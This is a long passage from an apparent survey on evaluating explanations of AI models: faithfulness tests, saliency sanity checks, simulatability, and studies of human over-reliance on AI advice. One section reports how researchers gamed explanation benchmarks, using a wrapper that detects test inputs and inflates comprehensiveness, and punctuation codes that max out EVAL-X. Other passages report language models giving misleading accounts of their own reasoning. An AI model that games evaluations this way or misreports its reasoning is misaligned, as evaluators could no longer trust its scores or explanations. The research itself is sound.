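- *Application-grounded* evaluation puts real users to work on the real task. Doctors make diagnoses with and without the explanations, for example, and the experimenter counts their errors. Doshi-Velez and Kim also want a comparison with explanations that people have written.
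- *Human-grounded* evaluation gives ordinary people a simplified task, such as choosing the better of two explanations or predicting a model's output.
- *Functionally grounded* evaluation involves no people. The researcher calculates some stand-in for quality, such as the number of branches in a decision tree.

Each level takes fewer resources than the one before it but is a less direct test of what people want to know. Doshi-Velez and Kim think calculated measures are most appropriate once experiments with people have validated the kind of model or measure involved. They also accept calculated measures for immature methods and where experiments on people would be unethical. *GFGE* (Zhong, 2026), which proposes a common framework for XAI methods, still describes the three levels as the usual classification.

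The scheme works better for usefulness than for faithfulness. An experiment with doctors tests usefulness more realistically than a calculation does, but the example of the highlighted commas shows that this isn't true of faithfulness. To find out whether an explanation is faithful, a tester has to experiment on the model.

### Taking away what the explanation names

One common experiment removes or replaces whatever the explanation names and measures how much the output changes. The invented bank's formula, 0.5 × income in thousands − 2 × missed payments, gave the refused applicant a score of 6, below the cut-off of 10. Suppose three explanations of the refusal each name one factor: missed payments, income, or time in the current job. The formula ignores time in the job, so changing that factor would not change the score. Martens and colleagues give a similar example of an unfaithful explanation,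 in which a bank cites "employment stability" although its model does not use it.

The tester first replaces only the named factor with the average applicant's value. Then the tester keeps the named factor and replaces everything else.

| Factor named | Applicant's value and the average | Score after replacing only this factor | Score after replacing everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payments | 3, average 1 | 10 | 9 |
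| Income | 24, average 30 | 9 | 10 |
| Years in current job | 2, average 6 | 6 | 13 |

Replacing the years in the job leaves the score at 6, which shows that the explanation citing them is false. Missed payments do best on both tests because replacing them moves the score the most, and keeping them is enough for a refusal even when the income is average.

With text classifiers, researchers usually measure the model's confidence in its output. Writing f(x) for its confidence on the whole text x, and e for the highlighted words, they calculate

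comprehensiveness = f(x) − f(x without e)

sufficiency = f(e) − f(x)

Higher scores are better on both measures. Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, give the example of a short film review that a classifier rates as positive with a confidence of 0.7. If removing the highlighted words lowers the confidence to 0.4, comprehensiveness is 0.3. *Towards Transparent AI* (2025), a survey of explainable language models, still describes both measures as widely adopted.

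As with attribution, the result depends on the comparison. If the tester compares the applicant with the typical refused applicant, who also has three missed payments, a correct explanation fails the test. The test can also miss causes when each is sufficient on its own. Suppose the bank refuses everyone with an income below 25 and everyone with more than two missed payments. Both rules apply to this applicant, so replacing either factor alone changes nothing, and both look irrelevant. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that such tests assume each part of the input contributes independently.

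Deleting words creates a further problem for text, because a review without its key words no longer looks like a review. The classifier may lose confidence because the input is strange rather than because it relied on those words. Some researchers retrain the model on texts with the words removed, but Hsia and colleagues object that the retrained model is no longer the one the explanation was about.

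Explanations that language models write do not highlight parts of the input, so researchers edit the question and check whether the explanation mentions whatever changed the answer. In *Walk the Talk?* (2025), a second language model lists the concepts in a question and writes realistic variants, each with one concept changed. The researchers then compare each concept's real effect on the answer with the influence the explanation attributes to it. On medical questions, they found that models sometimes gave misleading accounts of which evidence had influenced their decisions. Realistic rewriting avoids broken text, but it relies on the second model to change one concept without disturbing the others.

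This test applies to explanations written before or after the answer. *The Probabilities Also Matter* (2024) distinguishes it from the question of whether an answer depends on the reasoning written before it, which applies only to text such as a chain of thought.

### Randomising the model

A method that explains what a network has learnt should give a different result for a network that has learnt nothing. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They took a network trained to recognise objects in photographs and replaced its learnt weights with random ones, layer by layer, starting from the output. At each stage they made new saliency maps and compared them with the originals.

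The maps from the plain gradient and GradCAM changed as the network lost what it had learnt, but those from Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM stayed the same however much of the network was random. The team also trained networks on data with shuffled labels, which they could only memorise. Guided Backpropagation still marked most of a handwritten zero as relevant. Adebayo and colleagues compare this to explaining a diagnosis from a CT scan. If the explanation would be the same had the diagnoses been assigned at random, it doesn't explain how the scan relates to the diagnosis.

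People could easily have missed the failure because the highlighted pixels traced the outlines of objects, which viewers expect a sensible network to rely on. An edge detector, a simple program that uses no trained model, produced strikingly similar pictures. Two other methods had mixed results. A bird's outline remained visible in their maps after the researchers had randomised several blocks of the network, but the pattern of pixels counting for and against the output was no longer related to the original.

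A method that fails this test is useless for debugging, because its output does not depend on what the developer wants to debug. Passing proves much less, since even a program that turned a network's weights into random dots would pass, as long as different weights gave different dots. In a follow-up, *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021), every image method that left the gradients unmodified gave different output when the weights were randomised. The test therefore rules out some bad methods but helps little in choosing among the rest. Méloux and colleagues' finding that sparse autoencoders yield plausible explanations of random networks suggests that newer methods need the test too.

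### Planting a known cause

Nobody normally knows the real reason for a trained model's output, so researchers have nothing to check an explanation against. Nauta and colleagues describe two ways to set up a test in which the reason is known. Researchers can apply the explanation method to a model that people can already read, such as the loan formula, and see whether the explanations match how the formula works. Or they can train a model on artificial data in which only one thing predicts the answer, such as photographs in which a grey square marks all the dogs. If the model becomes almost perfectly accurate, it should be relying on the square, and a good explanation should highlight it. A model that often gets the answer wrong may never have learnt to use the square.

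Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, used planted reasons to test the tests themselves. They edited a language model's knowledge in two different ways, so that in one version Berlin was the capital of France and in the other London was. Both versions should deny that Paris is the capital of France, but for different reasons. An explanation that cites Berlin is faithful to one version and unfaithful to the other. Zaman and Srivastava then gave a faithfulness metric both explanations and checked whether the faithful one received the higher score. A metric's *diagnosticity* is the share of such pairs that it gets right:

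D = (pairs in which the faithful explanation scores higher) ÷ (all pairs)

The study tested seven well-known metrics on four kinds of task, with two language models. One task asked how many of "countertop", "grape" and "kiwifruit" are fruits. The answer is two, and it stayed two after an edit that made countertops fruit and grapes furniture. All seven metrics often did no better than choosing at random. Metrics with continuous scores did better than those with yes-or-no results.

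This is probably the most serious recent result against faithfulness scores for language models, because it casts doubt on scores that other papers report as evidence. However, the models were small, with about 7 and 9 billion parameters. In the main experiments, the researchers made the edits by putting the new facts in the prompt, and they wrote explanations to match instead of using the models' own. A metric might do better on larger models or more natural explanations, but anyone who relies on one should show that it does.

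One weakness of planted causes is that they are usually simple. A method that finds a grey square may still miss a combination of dozens of weak cues, which is closer to what a model might use to judge a loan application or an X-ray.

### Intervening on an internal state

Explanations of a model's internal mechanism need a different experiment. If a researcher is right that part of a network represents a person's name, changing that part should change what the model does with the name. In *From Correlation to Cause*, Munigety (2026) ran this experiment on GPT-2 small, an early language model. The model had to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a book to", where the right answer is "Mary".

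Munigety first copied activations from a run with one pair of names into a run with another. Copying the output of a single component late in the network restored the model's preference for the name in the first run. Munigety then trained a sparse autoencoder and found features that responded strongly to particular names and seemed to explain how the model kept track of who was who. Switching off one of these features weakened the model's preference for the right name by 0.7, compared with an average lead of 3.73. But with fifteen of them switched off together, the model still got 98% of the sentences right.

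The features represented the names, but the model could answer almost as well without them. The most selective features also tended to have the weakest effects, so a researcher who chose the clearest examples would have chosen some of the least important features. When Munigety changed the kind of sentence, the features often responded as before but had less effect on the answer.

All this comes from one small, old model and one simple task. Interventions can also make a feature seem less or more important than it is. Switching a feature off may change little because another part of the network carries the same information, as with the bank's two overlapping rules. It may also change a lot because it puts the network into a state that no real input would produce.

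Jacovi and Goldberg see little point in papers that find a counterexample and declare a method unfaithful. An explanation simplifies the model, so there will always be some inputs on which it won't match the model. They would prefer a graded standard, under which a method might be faithful enough for rating film reviews but not for answering questions, or for some inputs and not others. This is sensible, but it means testers also have to specify how faithful a method must be for the decision at hand.

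### When explanation methods disagree

Practitioners rarely run any of these tests. They often compare several methods and hope they agree. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who used attribution methods at work. Of these, 22 almost always used more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. One described a loan refusal in which a bankruptcy counted towards the refusal according to one method and against it according to another.

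Krishna and colleagues then compared six explanation methods on records of criminal defendants, credit applications, news stories and photographs. They measured, among other things, how many of the most important inputs two methods shared and how many they placed in the same rank. On news stories, most pairs of methods gave the same rank to fewer than a tenth of the top 11 words. On photographs, LIME and a version of SHAP agreed closely about which regions mattered (rank correlation 0.90), but two gradient-based methods that ranked individual pixels had a correlation of 0.001 with each other.

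The loan formula shows how methods can give different results without any of them being wrong. The gradient is the change in the score when an input rises by one, which is 0.5 for income and −2 for missed payments. Another standard method multiplies the gradient by the input, which gives 0.5 × 24 = 12 for income and −2 × 3 = −6 for missed payments. The comparison with an average applicant gave −3 for income and −4 for missed payments. Income is therefore the more important factor by the second method and the less important one by the other two, and it counts against the applicant only in the comparison with the average. These results seem contradictory if they are all read simply as "importance", but each correctly measures something different.

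This harmless kind of disagreement is harder to tell from error in a neural network, because several methods only approximate what they are supposed to measure. Krishna and colleagues found signs that disagreement grows with model complexity. In a separate online study, they showed practitioners pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of responses, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or did not know what to do.

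Two methods that agree may share a fault, so their agreement doesn't prove that their explanations are faithful. Practitioners can't rely on a faithfulness metric to settle the matter, because the metrics also disagree. In *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?*, Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues (2026) put worked examples with written explanations into the prompts of four language models. They chose the models' own explanations either at random or by one of two faithfulness metrics, which often favoured different explanations. Choosing by faithfulness improved the models' answers slightly on average, but made them worse for some combinations of metric, task and model.

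### Predicting what the system will do next

Someone who understands an explanation should be able to predict what the system will do with new inputs. Researchers call this simulatability, and they can score it without asking anyone's opinion. Doshi-Velez and Kim describe two forms. In forward simulation, people see an explanation and an input and predict the output. In counterfactual simulation, they also see the output and say what would have to change to get a different one. An applicant who knows the bank's formula can do both, but being told only that missed payments "counted against you" is not enough for either.

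Researchers usually judge a language model's explanation by whether it helps a reader predict the model's answer to a related question. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (2025) gives the example of a model that is asked whether dolphins swim, answers yes, and explains that all aquatic animals swim. A reader would then expect it to answer yes for starfish. If it answers no, the explanation has misled the reader, even though the answer about dolphins was right. The method is harder to apply to longer outputs, because a reader may be able to predict that a summary of a news report will mention the Olympic opening ceremony, but not the summary's exact words.

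*Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) tests a language model's explanation by having people use it to guess the model's answers to follow-up questions. Precision is the share of guesses that match the model's answers, and generality is how varied the questions are. Both matter, because if an explanation covers only near-copies of the original question, it can be precise while the reader learns little from it. Explanations from the leading models of 2023 often led people to expect the wrong answers. Neither precision nor generality correlated with how plausible the explanations seemed.

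More recent evidence is more favourable to models' explanations of themselves. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, had judges predict a model's answers to follow-up questions first without its explanation and then with it. This design is better because people can often guess a model's answer from general knowledge. The explanations helped both human judges and language models acting as judges. Accuracy rose by about 30 percentage points for a weaker model and 15 for a stronger one. Explanations written after the answer helped about as much as step-by-step reasoning written before it.

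How much an explanation seems to help depends on the judge and the questions, so a single figure for how helpful a model's explanations are would hide these differences. When the follow-up question included extra background facts, the stronger judge was already right 63% of the time without an explanation, against 41% for the weaker one, so it had less to gain. In many cases, the weaker judge gained most from questions that replaced a key term with a synonym or a broader word. The stronger judge had some of its largest gains on questions that changed a quantity, such as "all" to "some". The model judges also seem to have been able to decline to guess, so some of the gain may come from greater willingness to answer.

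An explanation can lead to correct predictions without reflecting how the system works, as with the decision trees that copied a network's answers. If the bank's poorer customers live in a few districts, a list of postcodes might predict its refusals fairly well, although the formula contains no postcodes. Hong and Roth follow earlier work in treating simulatability as a special case of faithfulness. But simulatability was one of the seven metrics that Zaman and Srivastava tested, and it often failed to pick out the faithful explanation. Simulatability is better evidence of what a reader has learnt about the system's behaviour than of what happened inside the system.

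### What people say and what they do

The easiest way to judge an explanation is to ask people what they think of it. On satisfaction scales, people rate from 1 to 5 how far they agree with statements such as "I understand how the AI made this recommendation" or "I trust this AI to assess the fat content of food". Hoffman and colleagues have proposed scales of this kind for satisfaction, trust and understanding. The answers have some value, since people who dislike an explanation may ignore it, but they are easy to manipulate. In a study by Himabindu Lakkaraju and Osbert Bastani, people trusted a biased model almost ten times more with misleading explanations than with truthful ones that revealed the bias.

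In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) checked satisfaction scales and simulatability against a real decision. They showed people photographs of meals and asked whether fat made up more than a certain share of the nutrients. A simulated AI, designed to make some mistakes, explained its answers with either four photographs of meals it treated as similar or a list of the ingredients it had recognised.

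In the simulatability test, 183 people predicted the AI's verdict. They were right 64% of the time whether the explanation showed similar meals or listed ingredients, and 62% of them preferred the similar meals. In the other experiment, 102 people judged the fat content themselves, and 65 of them saw the AI's advice with explanations. This time 63% preferred the ingredient lists and 65% trusted them more. But when the AI was wrong, people gave the right answer 63% of the time with the similar meals and only 48% with the ingredient lists.

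So the prediction scores did not show a difference that mattered in the real task, and the people doing the real task preferred the explanations that protected them less. People doing the prediction task did prefer the better explanations, but nobody could have known that without running the other experiment. Buçinca and colleagues think the tasks differ because people have to study an AI's explanation to predict its verdict, but can skip the explanation and accept the advice when making their own decisions. The way researchers observe people may also change the result. When 11 people did the real task while thinking aloud, which presumably made them pay more attention, 8 preferred the similar meals.

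People in the experiment were right 74% of the time with advice and explanations, 68% with advice alone and 46% with no AI, so the results do not show that explanations are useless. The experiment was also limited to a short online task about food, with little at stake. The results are a reason for caution when designers choose between explanations by asking users which they like or testing whether users can predict the AI.

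### How often researchers test with people

Few researchers test their explanations with people. Nauta and colleagues examined 312 papers from major conferences between 2014 and 2020 that introduced a method for explaining a model. A third of the papers offered only examples that looked reasonable, 58% included a quantitative test, and 22% tested the explanations with people. Only 23% of those user studies involved experts in the field the explanations were for, or about 5% of all the papers.

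Nauta and colleagues list 12 properties that a good explanation might have, including correctness, compactness and coherence with what people already know. Most papers with a quantitative test measured only one or two of them. Coherence was one of the two properties measured most often, ahead of correctness, so much of the testing that seemed rigorous measured whether explanations looked right.

Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) give a far lower figure in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*. They found 18,254 papers on explainable AI in a large database and identified a study involving people in only 128 of them, or 0.7%. This figure is probably too low. They looked for user studies only among the 253 papers whose titles or abstracts contained certain phrases, such as "user evaluation", so they would have missed studies described in other terms. Their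 total also includes any paper that mentions explainable AI, whether or not it proposes a method. The 22% figure is a better guide to work at leading conferences, at least up to 2020.

The 128 user studies that Suh and colleagues found were often weak. Thirteen did not report how many people took part. Many used students instead of the pilots, doctors or security experts the explanations were meant for, and many simply asked people whether they found the method explainable.

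This shortage of studies with real users makes the simpler tests harder to interpret. Doshi-Velez and Kim suggested building a large table with real tasks as rows and explanation methods as columns, and filling each cell with the result of an experiment. Researchers could then learn which simple measures predict success in which tasks, but with so few studies, most of the cells would be empty.

### When a score becomes a target

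Nauta and colleagues hope that developers will build measures of explanation quality into training, so that a model learns to be both accurate and explainable. This is reasonable for some properties. If people want short explanations, developers can train a model to produce them. But nobody can measure faithfulness directly, so a developer can raise a faithfulness score without making the explanations more faithful.

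Hsia and colleagues inflated explanation scores by putting a wrapper around a film-review classifier. The wrapper detected whether the input was a full review, the highlighted words alone, or a review with the highlighted words removed. It passed full reviews to the original classifier, so users with ordinary reviews would get essentially the same predictions and explanations as before. For highlighted words alone, it assigned complete confidence to the original output, and for reviews without them it assigned none. This raised one explanation method's comprehensiveness score from 0.18 to 0.89. Even randomly chosen highlights rose from 0.01 to 0.65, well above the 0.38 that LIME scored without the wrapper.

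A separate measure, EVAL-X, was meant to detect explanations that only encode the answer. For example, a tool might highlight a full stop in every positive review and a comma in every negative one. Another program could work out the answer from the highlighted punctuation, but a person would learn nothing about the reasons for it. Hsia and colleagues got the best possible EVAL-X scores with simple codes of this kind.

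These were deliberate tricks, and they do not show that anyone has cheated this way in practice. Ordinary optimisation can have a milder version of the same effect, known as Goodhart's law. When nobody is trying to raise a score, a high score may well be due mainly to faithful explanations. Once developers train or select for the score, they favour anything that raises it, and the easiest way to raise it may have little to do with faithfulness. A high score then no longer distinguishes faithful explanations from ones that merely do well on the test.

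The same applies to the other signs of quality. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) describes how to train models so that different explanation methods agree about them, which lets developers adjust the level of disagreement. Users may find the result less confusing, but they can no longer take the agreement as independent confirmation. Training language models on human approval rewards plausible explanations, but *Do Models Explain Themselves?* found that plausibility was unrelated to how well explanations predict behaviour. NLAs have a related weakness because their training directly rewards the reconstruction score.

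Testers can protect themselves by choosing a measure that was not used to train or select the explanations, such as a planted cause that the developer does not know about. They will need a new measure whenever developers start to optimise for the current one.

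## Do explanations help people rely on an AI system only when it is right?

People who make decisions with an AI system's help need appropriate reliance, which means following its advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Explanations might help them tell the difference, but many researchers measure trust instead. In *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025), people saw explanations of an optimisation program's output as rules, visual displays or ordinary language, and scores on a trust questionnaire rose with all three. The scores can't show whether this was an improvement, because people may already have trusted the program too much.

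### Over-reliance and under-reliance

*Over-reliance* is the share of wrong advice that a person follows, and *under-reliance* is the share of right advice that the person rejects. Suppose a loan officer decides 100 yes-or-no cases with advice that is right in 80 of them. The invented figures below compare the officer's decisions with and without explanations of the advice.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
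|---|---|---|
| Right advice followed (of 80) | 76 | 78 |
| Wrong advice followed (of 20) | 14 | 17 |
| All advice followed | 90 | 95 |
| Under-reliance | 4 ÷ 80 = 5% | 2 ÷ 80 = 2.5% |
| Over-reliance | 14 ÷ 20 = 70% | 17 ÷ 20 = 85% |
| Cases decided correctly | 76 + 6 = 82 | 78 + 3 = 81 |

With explanations, the officer follows two more pieces of right advice and three more pieces of wrong advice. Agreement with the system rises from 90 cases to 95, but accuracy falls. If p is the share of advice that is right, U is under-reliance and O is over-reliance, then for yes-or-no decisions

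accuracy = p(1 − U) + (1 − p)(1 − O)

The same change in behaviour can also raise accuracy. If the advice were right in 95 cases out of 100 and the officer's two error rates stayed as in the table, explanations would raise accuracy from about 92% to 93%. But the officer would be no better at spotting wrong advice, and would reach 95% by following all of it. Experimenters therefore need to report results separately for right and wrong advice.

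Relying on an AI only when it is right does not guarantee good decisions when there are more than two possible answers. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) gives a hypothetical example in which two people sort images into 1,000 categories with help from an AI that is right only 10% of the time. Both can always tell when it is right. Working alone, one is right 80% of the time and the other 50%, so with the AI they reach 82% (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8) and 55%.

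Fok and Weld also object to judging reliance by how each case turned out. Suppose a loan officer gets the same advice about two applicants with identical records, and only one defaults. Under the usual definition, following the advice is right for one applicant and wrong for the other. Fok and Weld prefer to call reliance appropriate when a person follows the advice in cases where the AI is more likely to be right than the person is. This is fairer to the officer, but experimenters would have to estimate how likely each is to be right. The usual measures still work for comparing groups with and without explanations on the same cases, because both groups are judged against the same outcomes.

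### Explanations that persuade

In Ellen Langer's photocopier experiment on empty explanations, 60% of people let a stranger go ahead of them when the stranger gave no reason. When the stranger said "because I have to make copies", 93% did, almost as many as when the stranger said they were in a rush.

In *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019) asked 30 people to use a diet app to plan meals for a mother who wanted to lose weight but disliked salad. The app recommended a salad for lunch. Ten people saw no explanations, ten saw real ones, and ten saw empty ones, such as a statement that the app needed the mother's details "because they are necessary for the algorithm". Nobody without explanations chose the salad, but four people in each of the other groups did. Two people without explanations agreed that they trusted the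 algorithm and its recommendations, compared with nine who saw empty explanations and ten who saw real ones.

The results are only suggestive, because each group had ten people, all with a background in IT. There was also no right answer, since the mother might have put up with salad to lose weight, so the experiment measured compliance rather than over-reliance. But Eiband and colleagues sensibly suggest that other researchers compare real explanations with empty ones as well as with none. Otherwise, an improvement may have nothing to do with the explanations' content.

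Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, found a different problem with earlier experiments that had reported benefits from explanations. In most of them, the AI was much more accurate than the people. In one study of fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 51% of the time, the AI alone 87%, and people with the AI's advice and explanations 75%. Anything that made people agree with the AI more often would have improved their accuracy, and using the AI's answers without human input would have been more accurate still.

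So the team chose questions that people and the AI answered about equally well. They recruited 1,626 people online to judge whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or to answer reasoning questions from the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools. The AI was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the LSAT questions. Participants who judged reviews earned a bonus for getting more than 90% right, which they couldn't do by accepting everything the AI recommended. Everyone who had the AI's help saw its recommendation and its confidence. Some also saw explanations, which highlighted the words that most influenced its recommendation on a review or gave a short written argument for an LSAT answer.

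On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time. When they saw the AI's recommendation and confidence, they were right 89% of the time, which was better than either people or the AI did alone. When they also saw explanations, they were right 88% of the time, which was not significantly different from 89%. Explanations also made no significant difference to overall accuracy on the other two tasks, even when a person had written them.

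This was partly because two effects cancelled out. On the beer reviews and LSAT questions, an explanation of the recommended answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, as with the loan officer. On the book reviews, however, explanations improved accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong. Most people found those reviews easy, so Bansal and colleagues think participants may have noticed the AI's obvious mistakes and learnt to rely on it less.

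The team also tried explaining both possible answers when the AI's confidence was low and only the recommended one when it was high. People became less inclined to accept the low-confidence recommendations, as intended, but their final accuracy did not improve significantly, possibly because someone who doubts the advice still has to work out the right answer.

### Showing people how the model works

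Highlighted words may be poor explanations, as they leave out most of what the model does. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested whether people do better when they can see the whole model. In four experiments, 3,800 people estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a formula. Some saw the formula's weights and others saw only its prediction. Most of the experiments also varied whether the formula used two or eight facts about each apartment. The predictions were the same for nearly every apartment, so the groups differed only in how the researchers presented the model.

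People who saw the weights of the two-fact formula were the best at guessing its predictions, but they followed those predictions no more closely than people who had the eight-fact formula with its weights hidden. More trust would have helped on ordinary apartments, where the model was more accurate than the people who adjusted its predictions.

The researchers then tested an apartment that the model badly overpriced. The formula added $350,000 for every bathroom, so it valued a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms at $700,000 more than the same apartment with one. People who saw the weights stayed closer to the inflated prediction than people who did not, even though seeing the bathroom weight should have helped them notice the problem. The researchers found the same result when they repeated the experiment with prices typical of the rest of the country.

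In the third experiment, participants estimated all the prices before they learnt about the model, and could revise them afterwards. The team measured how far each person moved towards the model's prediction m, from a first estimate u₁ to a final estimate u₂:

weight of advice = |u₂ − u₁| ÷ |m − u₁|

Someone who first guesses $800,000, sees a prediction of $1.2 million and settles on $1 million has moved halfway to the prediction, which is a weight of advice of 0.5. Weight of advice again did not differ significantly between the simplest model with visible weights and the most complex model with hidden weights. But people who saw the weights were no longer worse at correcting the prediction for the overpriced apartment.

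Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the numbers on the screen had distracted people from the odd combination of rooms. In the fourth experiment, they showed some participants a message saying that the apartment was unusual. Seeing the model's weights again made people worse at correcting the model, but only if they had not been shown the message. The short warning therefore helped participants more than a complete and faithful description of the model did.

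The participants were members of the public, not estate agents, and they used one simple formula. The researchers themselves had used the visible weights to work out which apartments the formula would overprice, but they had time to study it and were looking for its faults, while the participants were pricing one apartment after another.

### Explanations that make advice easier to check

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people accept wrong advice partly because checking it is too much work. In the food experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, for example, judging a meal from the AI's list of ingredients took about as much effort as judging it from the photograph. If they are right, an explanation should reduce over-reliance when the task is hard and the explanation is easy to check.

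Five studies with 731 people used mazes to test this. Participants had to decide which of four exits a maze led to. A simulated AI recommended an exit and was right 80% of the time, about as often as people working alone. Some participants also saw a highlighted path to the recommended exit. When the AI was wrong, the path went through a wall.

In small and medium-sized mazes, the highlighted path made no clear difference to over-reliance. In the largest mazes (50 by 50 squares), people who saw the path accepted fewer wrong answers and were more accurate overall. Giving the path in words ("left, up, right") did not help, because people had to trace it themselves. When the researchers coloured the path blue after the point where it crossed a wall, over-reliance fell to zero, although only 15 people saw this version. People also followed less wrong advice when a correct answer earned them 50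 cents instead of one cent, so some over-reliance seems to be a choice to save effort.

This is the best evidence that explanations can help people reject wrong advice, but the maze was an unusually favourable case. The researchers made sure that every wrong answer came with a visible mistake, whereas real systems often give plausible reasons for wrong answers. Vasconcelos and colleagues also describe earlier attempts to make people engage with explanations, for example by making them wait before seeing one. These attempts made people less likely to accept wrong advice, but also less likely to accept right advice. Making checking easier avoids this trade-off, at least in the maze, because people who check can confirm right answers as well as catch wrong ones.

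Fok and Weld turned the idea into a general reply to the negative results. They argue that an explanation improves a decision only to the extent that it lets the person verify the advice. A highlighted path does this because checking a route takes much less time than finding one. If the question is where Einstein was born, a sentence from a trusted encyclopedia stating that he was born in Ulm also does this. Highlighting praise for the special effects in a film review does not let the person verify that the review is positive, because the reviewer may go on to call the film terrible.

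On this view, most explanations of individual predictions cannot do what their designers want. Even a perfectly faithful list of the factors behind a loan refusal does not let the loan officer check whether the applicant would have defaulted. An explanation might still expose a serious fault, such as a system diagnosing lung cancer from a mark outside the lung. Fok and Weld expect this to be rare, because a wrong answer can rest on credible reasons. An officer who notices a bad reason may also reject advice that is correct.

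On their account, whether an explanation is faithful also matters little for a single decision. A path through a maze is equally easy to check whether or not the AI found the exit that way. They accept that faithful explanations may help with debugging and audits, and faithfulness matters more to someone who wants to know how a system will behave in other cases.

To support the account, they list 29 results from earlier experiments. They judged that the explanations did not allow verification in 24 of them. In those 24, the explanations never clearly enabled people and the AI to do better together than either did alone. The pair did better in three of the 24, but the AI's advice and confidence were enough to achieve this without explanations. In the five results where they judged that verification was possible, the pair did better than either alone.

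This pattern is weaker evidence than it looks. Fok and Weld classified the explanations after the results were known, when it is easy to decide that a helpful explanation must have been checkable. One of the five successes was an experiment with a trivia game. Bansal and colleagues, including Fok and Weld, had previously listed an experiment with that game among those where a person and the AI together did not beat the AI alone.

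Predictions made in advance are a better test of Fok and Weld's account, and they offer some. If people have to decide which of a maze's three exits is closest, Fok and Weld predict that showing the path to the recommended exit won't help, because another exit might be closer, but that showing the shortest path to each exit will. Their account is probably right about why so many explanations fail. It also implies that no explanation can help much with some decisions, including many about what a person will do in future.

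### The average over 106 experiments

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It measured differences in performance with Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

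Vaccaro and colleagues found that people with AI help did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than either people or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23). Explanations made no significant difference to the second comparison, where the effect was −0.25 in the 142 results with explanations and −0.21 in the 228 without. Showing the AI's confidence made no significant difference either. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that researchers pay less attention to explanations and confidence and more to which tasks people and AI systems should each do.

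This is strong evidence against the idea that explanations generally improve decisions. It is weaker evidence about any particular kind of explanation, because the analysis groups all explanations together and compares experiments that also differed in other ways. Even if explanations that people could check did help, a few of them would hardly affect the average. The results also describe overall performance, so a fall in under-reliance could have cancelled out a rise in over-reliance.

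The relative skill of the people and the AI mattered much more. When people were better than the AI at a task, the combination beat both (g = 0.46), but when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). One set of experiments used the same design for different tasks. When identifying birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. When detecting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues think that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. This fits the verifiability account, since a skilled person can check more of the advice without an explanation.

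This result is discouraging for anyone who hopes that explanations will let people supervise systems more capable than themselves. People need the most help where the AI is better than they are, but their involvement tended to reduce accuracy in those cases. Still, a person who prevents a few disastrous errors may be worth having even if they lower average accuracy by rejecting some good advice.

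### Explanations, sources and uncertainty from language models

Most of these experiments used systems that chose from a short list of answers. A language model usually gives supporting details along with its answer, whether or not the user asks for them, and these details may not reflect how the model reached the answer.

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, first watched 16 people think aloud while answering questions with ChatGPT. The participants looked for sources and grew suspicious when the model contradicted itself. In a later experiment, 308 people answered difficult factual questions with help from a fictional model called Theta, whose responses the researchers had prepared using ChatGPT and Perplexity, an AI search tool. They varied whether the answer was right, whether it included an explanation, and whether it included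 links to sources.

Explanations made people more likely to accept both right and wrong answers, as Bansal and colleagues had found with older systems. Sources made people more likely to accept right answers, though less so than explanations did, and less likely to accept wrong ones. People also followed fewer wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself than when it was consistent or absent. This finding is less certain because only three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contained contradictions, and the researchers had not inserted them deliberately.

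These results for language models are mostly consistent with the earlier findings. A fluent explanation still persuades people whether or not the answer is right, while sources and contradictions give them something to check. However, language models provide explanations by default, so users may be exposed to this effect even if nobody has decided that an explanation would help them. Kim and colleagues also found that people who saw explanations or sources were more confident in their answers and less likely to want to ask a follow-up question, which could have exposed a mistake.

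Kim and colleagues describe several recent studies in which researchers highlighted the uncertain parts of a model's response or added phrases expressing doubt. Some of these methods helped people rely on the model appropriately and others did not. These signals can help only if the model is less likely to be right when it expresses doubt. The good results with confidence scores on the beer reviews do not show whether the scores themselves helped, because everyone who received advice also saw the AI's confidence.

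The benefit that Kim and colleagues measured from showing sources may shrink in everyday use if people treat a link as a sign of quality and do not open it. In an earlier study of search tools based on language models, people rarely clicked on the links. Other researchers found that such tools often cited inaccurate sources or made statements that their sources did not support.

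## Do explanations help developers find and fix faults?

A wrong explanation does less harm in debugging than in a decision such as whether to grant a loan, because a developer can test it before acting on it and loses only some time. A loan officer usually has to act on an explanation straight away, and could refuse someone a loan because of a wrong one.

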